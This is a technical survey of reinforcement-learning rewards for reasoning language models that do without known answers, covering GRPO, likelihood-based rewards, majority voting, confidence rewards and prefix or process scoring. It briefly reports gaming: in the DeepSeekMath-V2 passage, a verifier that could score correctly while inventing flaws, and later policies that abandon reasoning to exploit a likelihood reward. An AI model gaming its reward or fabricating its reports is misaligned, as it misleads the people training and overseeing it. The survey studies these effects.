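# Reward designs for reasoning models that do not depend on known correct answers

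## Where the known answer enters training, and what can take its place

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Much of these models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule usually depends on a *known answer*, a correct answer supplied with the question (also called the ground truth, the gold answer or the label). Many questions don't come with one, and researchers have proposed many rewards that don't need it. Understanding these rewards requires knowing the method they modify, so this section describes that method first.

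*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods scored responses with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether a response is correct, usually by comparing it with the known answer.

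### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step uses 32 questions. For each question, the *policy* (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) samples 16 complete responses, or *rollouts*, for a total of 512. A rollout consists of a *trace*, the written reasoning, followed by a final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can find it. The program compares this answer with the known one, and the trace is not graded. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second, equally weighted reward goes to rollouts that follow the required format.

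DeepSeek's training data included about 26,000 mathematics questions of this sort, as well as programming problems, for which a suite of tests serves as the known answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% correct on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

Between the rewards and the update stands an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each rollout an *advantage*, which is the rollout's reward relative to the others for the same question. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

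$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Take a question whose known answer is 12, and eight rollouts. Two end in 12, four in 15, one in 9 and one in 20. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two correct rollouts and lowers it in the other six. More exactly, training maximises the average over rollouts of

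$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the new policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio far from 1 in the favoured direction. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

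The model learns only from differences in reward within a group, so it learns nothing from a question if all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks for those laboratories. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task.

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of producing larger advantages on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With one success in eight instead of two, the lone correct rollout gets +2.65. Some later variants drop the division; *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names Dr. GRPO as one. The division matters more when the reward isn't simply right or wrong. Multiplying every reward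 in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, so a score that varies between 0.61 and 0.63 across a group changes the policy about as much as one that varies between 0 and 1.

The known answer enters the formula and the update only through $r_i$. GRPO will run with any procedure that assigns a number to a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, took its rewards from a learned reward model instead of an answer key, although that model had itself been trained on judgements of whether final answers were right.

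Whether it will teach the right thing is another matter. Suppose that no one knows the answer is 12, and that the reward goes to whichever answer is most frequent in the group, as in a method called TTRL. The same eight rollouts now give this:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the known answer | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1 |
| 15 | 4 | −0.58 | +1 |
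| 9 or 20 | 1 each | −0.58 | −1 |

The arithmetic works just as smoothly, and the update now pushes the policy away from the correct answer.

### Why known answers run short

Cost is the first reason people give for doing without known answers, and probably the weakest. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a training task (a prompt and a grader) costs $200 to $2,000 in most cases, though rare software tasks reach $20,000. Plain mathematics questions are easier to produce. But the same article cites an estimate by the company Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so for a well-funded laboratory the task often costs less than the computing. The interviewees complained instead about quality control, both finding people to oversee the task writers and making sure that the writers had really checked their work.

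Many fields lack answers that a program can compare. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the share fell to 45.4%. Reference answers in their own school mathematics data averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with one word or slightly more in GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of mathematics questions. Proofs are even harder to check, so DeepSeek left them out of the R1 training data. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that even when a question has a short answer, a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors and still receive a reward of 1.

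Other questions have no known answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in a field. In mathematics, this quickly became a real problem. When AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, it was still fair to object, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) did, that these were puzzles with known answers.

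On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof checkers. They had no answer key, and one would hardly have helped, because mathematicians wanted the proof and a model could guess the final answer, which is the single word "true".

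### No verifier, no known answer, no human input

"Verifier-free", "label-free" and "unsupervised" mean three different things, but descriptions of the alternatives use them so loosely that a reader can take them to mean the same thing.

VeriFree, RLPR and NOVER don't need a verifier, but they still need every known answer. They use a language model to measure how probable the known answer is after the policy's trace, instead of checking the policy's own answer. This helps with the 34-word answers above, because no program has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. The methods don't reduce the labelling needed, however. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that all three keep the supplied pairs of questions and reference answers.

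A true verifier can also work without a known answer. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can evaluate any proposed expression and check whether it equals the target, even if no one has solved the puzzle before. Lean can likewise check a proof without a reference proof. Majority voting also needs no known answer, but it still compares each response with a reference answer, as RLVR does. That reference is a *pseudo-label*, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct.

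Needing no human input is a much stronger claim than needing no known answers, and it is literally true of hardly any method. He et al. define unsupervised RLVR as learning from reward signals "derived without relying on human efforts", but this condition applies only to the reward. They train some of their models on competition problems that people wrote. Yang et al. explicitly say that people may still supply the goals, initial data, tools and tests. They find it useful to distinguish human contributions by how much each can be reused, since an expert answer serves one question while the rules of a game can score any number of matches.

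### Six kinds of evidence

What a reward is based on is more informative than which of these labels it has. The list starts with evidence about the particular question and ends with a property of the policy alone.

1. **An answer key.** Someone has supplied the correct answer, and a program or a model compares the rollout with it. This is ordinary RLVR.
2. **The likelihood of a reference answer.** The known answer is still there, but the evidence is the probability a model gives it after reading the trace, so a model's own beliefs now enter the reward.
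3. **An outside check without a key.** A program, a proof checker or a body of existing text settles whether the output is acceptable. The evidence comes from outside the policy, but it is only as good as the specification: a program can pass incomplete tests and be wrong.
4. **A model's judgement.** A language model reads the response and gives a verdict with no reference to lean on. Su and colleagues consider this harder than judging against a reference, and compare it to finding the first mistake in a solution.
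5. **Agreement among samples.** The evidence is that several rollouts ended in the same place. The content of the reasoning usually plays no part.
6. **Confidence.** The reward comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own tokens. A single rollout is enough, and nothing outside the policy is involved.

The order reflects the kind of evidence, which is only loosely related to its reliability. A proof checker is more trustworthy than a carelessly compiled answer key, and a judge trained on experts' grades differs from a policy that grades its own work.

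The last four kinds are label-free, meaning here that they need no known answer. At one end, training with a compiler or proof checker still uses a verifier, but no answer key. At the other end, a self-rewarding language model both writes the responses and judges them. Majority voting falls between these. It follows the same procedure as RLVR, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, but the answer to match comes from the policy's own responses. Confidence rewards also come from the policy, but they don't involve matching answers.

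### Two classifications that disagree

The published surveys divide the field differently. He and colleagues use two classes. *Intrinsic* rewards come from the model alone, based on its confidence or the agreement among its rollouts. *External* rewards come from unlabelled text, for instance by rewarding a correct prediction of the next token, or from tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find. They exclude general-purpose self-rewarding because they study tasks with verifiable answers.

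Yang and colleagues use a ladder on which human supervision recedes, with levels from L0 to L4:

- At L0, people supply an answer or a judgement for every training question. Ordinary RLVR with an answer key belongs here.
- At L1, a reusable evaluator carries human criteria over to new responses.
- At L2, the reward no longer depends mainly on human evaluation. It comes from the model's own statistics, from a stored reference or from an environment such as a code interpreter.
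- L3 and L4 concern a separate matter, namely who creates the tasks and environments.

Models that train themselves as judges fall on the border between L1 and L2.

The two schemes classify DeepSeekMath-V2 differently. Yang and colleagues put it at L1, as human-grounded, while He and colleagues cite it as an external method, in the same passage as compilers and Lean. Its training supports both readings. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier, here a language model that analyses a proof and scores it, to reproduce those scores. For a predicted score $s'$ and an expert score $s$, the verifier earned a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, provided that it kept to the required format. Experts also graded the verifier's analyses, because it could otherwise earn full reward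 by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure took over all the labelling. It sampled many analyses of each new proof, had the model check whether the reported flaws were real, and gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof got a 1.

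So people supplied the standard, but by the end they no longer applied it. Yang and colleagues classify the reward by the human origin of its standard, while He and colleagues classify it by the difference in difficulty between writing a proof and checking one. The L1 placement seems the better guide to how far the reward can be trusted. He and colleagues argue for external rewards on the grounds that the check is independent of the policy and does not weaken as the policy improves. That is true of a compiler but not of a learned verifier. Shao and colleagues kept retraining their verifier because the proof writer, as it improved, produced proofs that the verifier could misjudge. The proof writer also started each round from the verifier's own weights. Classified by the kind of evidence it uses, this reward is a model's judgement. The same is true of the "external" reward that He and colleagues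 test, in which the policy judges its own Countdown solutions although a program could have checked them.

The ladder can place two methods at different levels even when both use the same questions and the same expert-written answers. If a program compares the policy's answer with the expert's, the method is at L0. If the reward is instead the probability that the policy gives to the expert's answer, as in VeriFree, the method is at L2, "beyond human evaluation". The two methods use the known answer differently in training, but they need it equally. Yang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a separate answer for every task remains close to per-instance supervision.

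## Rewarding reasoning for making a reference answer more likely

In these methods, the policy writes a reasoning trace and stops where its own answer would begin. The training program then appends the expert's reference answer and computes the probability the policy assigns to each token of that answer. A trace that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward. Scoring takes little time because the policy generates no new text. *NOVER* (2025), which describes one such method, reports that scoring takes about 5% of training time.

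### VeriFree: a probability in place of a pass mark

The simplest version is VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. For a question $x$, a trace $z$ and a known answer $y^*$, the reward is

$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward that ordinary RLVR would give a trace over many sampled answers. Suppose that after some trace the policy gives the correct answer, 12, with probability 0.3. RLVR samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's gradient estimate never has higher variance than RLVR's.

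The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big].$$

The first term changes how likely the trace is. In practice, VeriFree replaces $R(z)$ in this term with an advantage, the reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. The second term trains the policy to write the known answer after that trace, weighted by $R(z)$, the probability the policy already gives that answer. If a trace concludes "a total of 7 apples" when the answer is 6, the policy gives 6 a tiny probability, so VeriFree hardly trains it to reason its way to 7 and then write 6.

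Pasting the reference answer after the trace can create tokens at the join that the policy would not have produced itself, because the way text is split into tokens depends on the neighbouring characters. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues end the trace one character early, before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer. Training was unstable without this change.

A more basic limitation is that the reward recognizes only one correct string. If the reference answer is 8/5, a reasoning trace that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets little reward. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set improved results only slightly, so this limitation seems to do modest harm when answers are short.

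The main experiment used about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a learned verifier, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that judges whether two answers agree. These are the accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that ranges from law to physics:

| Base model | Before training | Learned verifier | VeriFree |
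|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

Most of the gain appears with either reward. VeriFree's main advantage is that it doesn't require training, storing and querying a second model.

### RLPR: averaging tokens and subtracting a baseline

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely token can ruin it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, which might reflect only a choice between synonyms, multiplies the product by five. The mean barely moves, from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the mean:

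$$r(z) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}), \qquad \hat r(z) = \mathrm{clip}\big(r(z) - r',\, 0,\, 1\big).$$

Here $r'$ is the same mean computed with no trace. Some answers are easy to guess from the question, so the subtraction is meant to credit a trace only for what it adds. But with GRPO, subtracting the same number from every rollout for a question leaves the advantages unchanged. The baseline can then affect training only through the clipping, which gives a reward of 0 to every trace that does no better than having no trace. Yang and colleagues add that the subtraction does not identify a causal effect of the trace. A trace might make an answer written in words more probable just by using the same vocabulary.

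RLPR also skips questions on which the rewards vary little, because GRPO tends to inflate tiny differences in a continuous reward. The threshold for skipping follows the recent average spread of rewards. In ablations on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, removing the baseline lowered the score by 2.7 points, removing the filter lowered it by 2.9, and replacing the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered it by 21.9.

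Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. Its average over seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical, rose from 40.9 to 53.6. Rule-based RLVR reached 52.6, and General Reasoner, which uses a learned verifier, reached 52.0. The advantage over rule-based RLVR was larger on Llama 3.1 8B (42.3 against 38.5) and smaller on Gemma 2 2B (26.0 against 25.3).

Part of the explanation is that rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Human annotators marked responses to 50 general and 50 mathematical questions, and Yu and colleagues measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Rules scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions. A learned verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. RLPR's reward scored higher than that verifier on both, even when the probabilities came from a model with only half a billion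 parameters.

VeriFree had matched or beaten a learned verifier on Qwen3, but when Yu and colleagues reran it on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged only 49.4, behind both kinds of verifier. They also found it sensitive to the wording of the training prompt. I would not draw strong conclusions from small differences between these methods across papers.

### JEPO and NOVER: answers too long to match

A proof of several hundred tokens has a probability so close to zero that VeriFree has almost nothing to reward. Logarithms keep such numbers usable, since they turn the product into a sum. JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, starts from the log-probability of the known answer averaged over all the traces the policy might write. Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of that quantity's gradient, so JEPO maximises a lower bound. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm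 of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

The bound can be loose. With two equally likely traces that give the known answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the left side is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ and the right side is $-1.20$. JEPO tightens it by averaging over a group of $G$ traces before taking the logarithm:

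$$\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j).$$

A trace's advantage is the amount by which this value exceeds the same value computed without that trace.

JEPO's update also trains the policy on the known answer, with the same weight after good and bad traces. Zhou and colleagues object that this teaches the policy to write a known answer of 6 even when its reasoning led to 7. The objection is weaker for short answers, where Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best. For long answers, they needed a weight near 1. On MATH, with Llama 3.1 models, JEPO roughly matched reinforcement learning that used a symbolic checker. Tang and colleagues still prefer the checker where a good one exists, because it can accept equivalent expressions.

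NOVER is aimed at free-form tasks such as story writing and translation. It scores a trace by the perplexity of the known answer, which is lower when the answer is more probable:

$$P(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_t \log \pi_p(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})}{|y^*|\,N(|z|)}\right), \qquad N(n) = \max(1,\, 1+\log n).$$

The probabilities come from a slowly updated copy of the policy, $\pi_p$, so the scoring doesn't shift with every update. Perplexities vary widely between questions, which made training unstable, so the reward depends only on a trace's rank in its group. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, only the best trace gets a reward.

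The factor $N$ is meant to correct a length bias, but when two traces make the answer equally probable, it gives the longer one a lower perplexity and so a better rank. A separate efficiency reward counteracts this by counting how many other traces are both longer and worse. On seven sets of tasks, *NOVER* reports an average of 47.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 31.1% before training and 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the known answers.

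### When the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested most of these rewards under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. The choice of reward made little difference when answers were short. Llama's score on MATH rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with the ordinary 0-or-1 reward, 43.3% with the log-probability and 44.2% with VeriFree's probability.

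Those figures are for a model that always picks its most likely next token. When the model sampled its answers instead, its score with the log-probability reward fell to 34.7%, compared with 41.4% for VeriFree. Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the VeriFree reward but greatly reduces the log-probability reward. The log-probability reward therefore trains the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

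The methods differed much more on long answers. On proofs, VeriFree left Llama's perplexity on the reference unchanged at 3.62, while the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, the same as supervised fine-tuning with no trace. During training with the log-probability reward, the average trace shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting, as the policy stopped reasoning and learned to predict the proofs directly.

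Kwiatkowski and colleagues attributed the initial shortening of traces to a correlation that existed before training. Among the model's traces for the same question, longer ones tended to give the correct answer a lower log-probability. Penalizing short traces kept them long but made the results worse, and the researchers have no complete explanation. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs with JEPO, but they trained about ten times as long, so more compute may help.

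Yang and colleagues conclude from this that apparent gains from log-probability rewards may partly reflect shorter traces instead of uniformly better reasoning. For the long proofs, shorter traces may explain even more of the gains than that suggests. They explain the gains on short answers poorly, because those traces shrank at first and then grew back. Qwen's traces on MATH grew from 222 tokens before training to 381 at the end, while its accuracy more than doubled.

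### GeneralThinker: the answer as a guide to single tokens

All of these rewards give one score to a whole trace. P2S instead rewards segments of a trace, and *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the known answer a second time to divide credit among tokens. *GeneralThinker* starts with the log-probability reward. The policy then recomputes the probability of each token in its trace with the known answer included in the prompt. Each token's score is its log-probability in this second pass minus its log-probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer well get a larger share of the credit. A cap prevents this adjustment from changing the sign of an advantage.

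In the main comparison, on a Qwen2.5 model, the average accuracies were:

| Benchmarks | Before training | 0-or-1 reward | Log-probability reward | GeneralThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science (7) | 28.8% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| General (4) | 31.2% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 37.0% |

The plain log-probability reward again matches answer checking on mathematics, and it does better on general questions. The evidence for the token scores is weaker. More than half of their 2.5-point gain on mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a competition set with 40 problems, where four more correct answers add ten points. Without the cap and a limit on extreme scores, the token adjustment lowered the general average to 34.3%. Piao and Park also warn that the scores may favour tokens that merely reveal the answer.

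### Taking the known answer away

Zhou and colleagues report that "model confidence" rose with accuracy during training, with a correlation of 0.82. They measured the policy's confidence in the known answer, so the measure requires an answer key and cannot replace one.

The following derivation is original to this report. It keeps the rewards unchanged and replaces $y^*$ with something the policy can supply. Here $p_z(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ after trace $z$, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average of $p_z(y)$ over traces, which is the marginal probability of $y$.

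**A sampled answer.** Let the policy draw its own answer $y$ after the trace, and pay $\log p_z(y)$. The expected reward is

$$\sum_y p_z(y)\log p_z(y) = -H(Y \mid x, z),$$

the negative entropy of the answer given the trace. It reaches its maximum of 0 when the trace leaves the policy certain, whatever it is certain of, so this is a confidence reward. (Yang and colleagues note the same identity for the log-probability of a whole response.) JEPO's second term, which used to teach the correct answer, now does nothing on average, because $\sum_y p_z(y)\nabla\log p_z(y) = \nabla \sum_y p_z(y) = 0$. Using VeriFree's plain probability instead gives an expected reward of $\sum_y p_z(y)^2$, the chance that two answers drawn after the same trace agree. That is also a measure of confidence.

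A soft majority vote uses the **most frequent answer** in the group, $\hat y$, as the reference and rewards each trace with $p_z(\hat y)$. With $\hat y$ held fixed, this is the probability that an answer sampled after the trace matches the majority, so it equals the trace's expected majority-vote reward. As in VeriFree, this removes the randomness of sampling an answer, but it doesn't make the pseudo-label any more likely to be correct.

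**A sampled answer, minus what was already likely.** Pay $\log p_z(y) - \log \bar p(y)$. With a known answer the second term would be the same for every trace and would cancel out of the advantages. Now it depends on which answer the policy drew, and it favours answers that are rare overall. Averaged over answers and traces, the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_y p_z(y)\log\frac{p_z(y)}{\bar p(y)} = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x, Z) = I(Y; Z \mid x),$$

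the mutual information between trace and answer, or how much the trace reveals about which answer will follow. This is no measure of correctness either. If half the traces lead with certainty to 15 and half to 20, the mutual information is $\log 2$, the most that two equally likely answers allow, even though the correct answer is 12. If every trace leads to 12, it is zero.

Suppose there are two equally likely traces for that question. Trace A is sound but leaves some doubt, and after it the policy gives the answers 12, 15 and 20 probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Trace B contains a slip, and after this trace the probabilities are 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. Averaged over the two traces, 15 has a probability of 0.635 and 12 has 0.31, so 15 is the expected majority answer.

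| Reward | Trace A | Trace B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the known answer, 12 | 0.60 | 0.02 | A |
| Log-probability of the known answer | −0.51 | −3.91 | A |
| Expected log-probability of a sampled answer | −0.90 | −0.15 | B |
| Probability of the majority answer, 15 | 0.30 | 0.97 | B |
| Contribution to mutual information | 0.23 | 0.34 | B |

In a group of these two traces, GRPO gives the trace with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their rewards. Each substitute therefore exactly reverses the update to the traces.

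No adjustment to these formulas would help, because none of them depends on which answer is correct. Swapping the probabilities of 12 and 15 after each trace would raise the policy's accuracy from 31% to 63.5% and make B the better trace, but the last three rows of the table would not change.

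## Scoring partial solutions when the answer is known

A reward based only on the final answer gives every step in a solution the same credit. Under GRPO, an error in the last line therefore also lowers the probability of good early steps. If another rollout starts with the same steps and ends correctly, the update pushes the probability of those steps both up and down.

Failed solutions often start with correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, ran an automatic error detector over 3,000 wrong rollouts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. They then restarted the model from such openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On eight problems, all 32 complete attempts had failed but at least one restart succeeded, while the opposite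 happened on only one. However, the comparison favours the restarts because each opening got 32 continuations, so a problem with 32 failed attempts could get up to 1,024 restarts.

### The value of a prefix

To say how much a step helped, one needs a number for the solution before the step and another for the solution after it. The usual choice is the *prefix value*, the probability that a solution continued from a given prefix ends in the correct answer:

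$$V(p) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, p),$$

where $x$ is the question and $p$ the prefix. Before the first step, this is the model's ordinary solve rate. After the final answer, it is 1 or 0.

Value differs from correctness. A prefix without mistakes has a low value if it begins an approach that the model can't finish, and a prefix with a mistake has a high value if the model usually corrects it later. Value also depends on which model writes the continuation.

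### Counting correct endings

The direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to let a model finish the solution $N$ times and count how often it reaches the known answer. Math-Shepherd (2024) labelled solution steps this way and used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. People had labelled the 800,000 steps in an earlier dataset, PRM800K.

Counting how many continuations reach the correct answer takes a lot of compute and gives noisy estimates. *From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) estimates that Math-Shepherd needed about 35.6 million continuations, eight for each of ten steps in 445,000 solutions. Even with eight continuations, an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.18 if the true value is 0.5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a scorer to predict a distribution over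 the value that accounts for the observed count, instead of treating the observed fraction as exact. When scorers were used to pick the best of 16 solutions, this change improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the model.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object that such a score reflects what comes after a step rather than whether the step is right, which makes the error hard to find. This is a serious problem for an error detector but a smaller one for a reward, which is meant to favour steps that lead to correct answers.

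The alternative from Jia and colleagues needs no continuations. A scorer estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and a weighted average combines these estimates, giving more weight to the highest probabilities. Training adjusts the scorer so that this average predicts whether the final answer is wrong. When they used only the highest probability instead of the average, the scorer learned to judge the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix a meaningless score. The method assumes that every step is right if the final answer is right, so it trains the scorer to accept wrong steps in solutions that still reach the right answer.

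### Forcing an early answer

A test that needs less compute stops the trace partway and asks for the answer immediately. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut a trace at several points, close the reasoning section and append a sentence that begins "If I were to give the final answer now". They sample four short answers at each cut and record the fraction that match the known answer.

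The fraction of forced answers that are correct measures whether the model can answer now, not whether it would succeed after more thinking. If a prefix has set up the right equation but not solved it, the fraction of full continuations that end correctly may be 0.9, while the forced answers may all be wrong.

Wang and colleagues use the result to improve the model's confidence estimates. A small network uses the policy's internal state at each cut to estimate how likely the forced answer is to be right. The policy then receives a bonus equal to the average estimate at cuts where at least half the forced answers were correct, minus the average at the other cuts. In their main experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter model, calibration improved, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.130 to 0.091. Accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems did not improve; it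 was 61.8%, against 62.1% with GRPO.

### Testing a prefix on weaker models

The Prefix Utility Model (PUM), which Zhou, Cao and Ye introduce, starts from the *gain* that a prefix gives to another model, called a student. If student $s$ solves question $x$ with probability $q_s(x,p)$ when given prefix $p$, and with probability $q_s(x,\emptyset)$ from scratch, the gain is

$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\emptyset).$$

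Six small student models each generate eight continuations from every prefix. The researchers rescale each student's gains, average them, and turn the averages into 280,000 comparisons between prefixes for the same question. They then train a 4-billion-parameter scorer on these comparisons to rank the better prefix higher. After training, the scorer can score new prefixes without the student models or an answer key.

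Zhou, Cao and Ye present gain as an improvement on value because it subtracts what the solver could already do. In their comparisons, though, both prefixes belong to the same question, so the subtraction cancels:

$$g_s(x,p_1) - g_s(x,p_2) = q_s(x,p_1) - q_s(x,p_2).$$

The baseline can affect the labels only through the rescaling. Any advantage over scorers trained on values probably comes from something else, perhaps pooling six students or training on comparisons.

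The choice of students matters. They agree only moderately about individual prefixes, though more when their abilities are similar. Weighting the scorer towards the weakest students worked better for selecting answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while weighting it towards the strongest worked better for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Predicting the rest of a reference solution

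Counting matches doesn't work when answers are hard to match automatically. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the policy's trace with a reference solution. The policy first receives the question and the known answer, then writes several candidate solutions. The training program discards those in the wrong format and, for the reference, picks the one that makes the known answer most probable. This check is weaker than proofreading, since a flawed argument can also make the right answer probable.

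The program then cuts the policy's ordinary trace, written without the answer, into equal segments. For the prefix $p_i$ that ends with segment $i$, the score is

$$r_i = \max_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_{\text{masked}})\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the part of the reference solution from step $t$ onwards and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the prefix with its content hidden. A prefix scores well if it makes some later part of the reference easier to predict. The last segment's score is the log-probability of the known answer, as in the likelihood rewards for whole traces. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference may score poorly.

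P2S averages these scores into one reward per rollout, with more weight on later segments, so all tokens in a trace still share an advantage. It uses that reward only when no rollout in the group earns credit for its answer. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with P2S reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for RLPR and 63.3% for VeriFree. On medical questions, P2S reached 24.3%, RLPR 22.9% and VeriFree 22.2%, compared with 21.8% for the model before this training.

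A poor reference was worse than none. Accuracy on DROP was 68.4% without the segment scores and 66.2% when the segment scores used a randomly chosen candidate as the reference.

### Rewarding everything before the first error

Liu and colleagues avoid estimating values. They argue that nobody can say what the right score for a step is, whereas the position of the first mistake has a definite answer. Their method, VPPO, runs a process reward model only on rollouts with a wrong final answer and treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Tokens are then worth:

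- 1 throughout a correct rollout
- 0.5 in the rewarded opening of a wrong rollout
- 0 in the rest of a wrong rollout

VPPO averages the token rewards within each rollout, averages those means across the group, and subtracts the result from each token's reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not then divide by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, and the opening 40% of each gets a reward of 0.5 per token, the group average is 0.2. Tokens in the openings then get an advantage of +0.3, and the rest get −0.2. GRPO would provide no training signal here because all eight rollouts would have the same reward.

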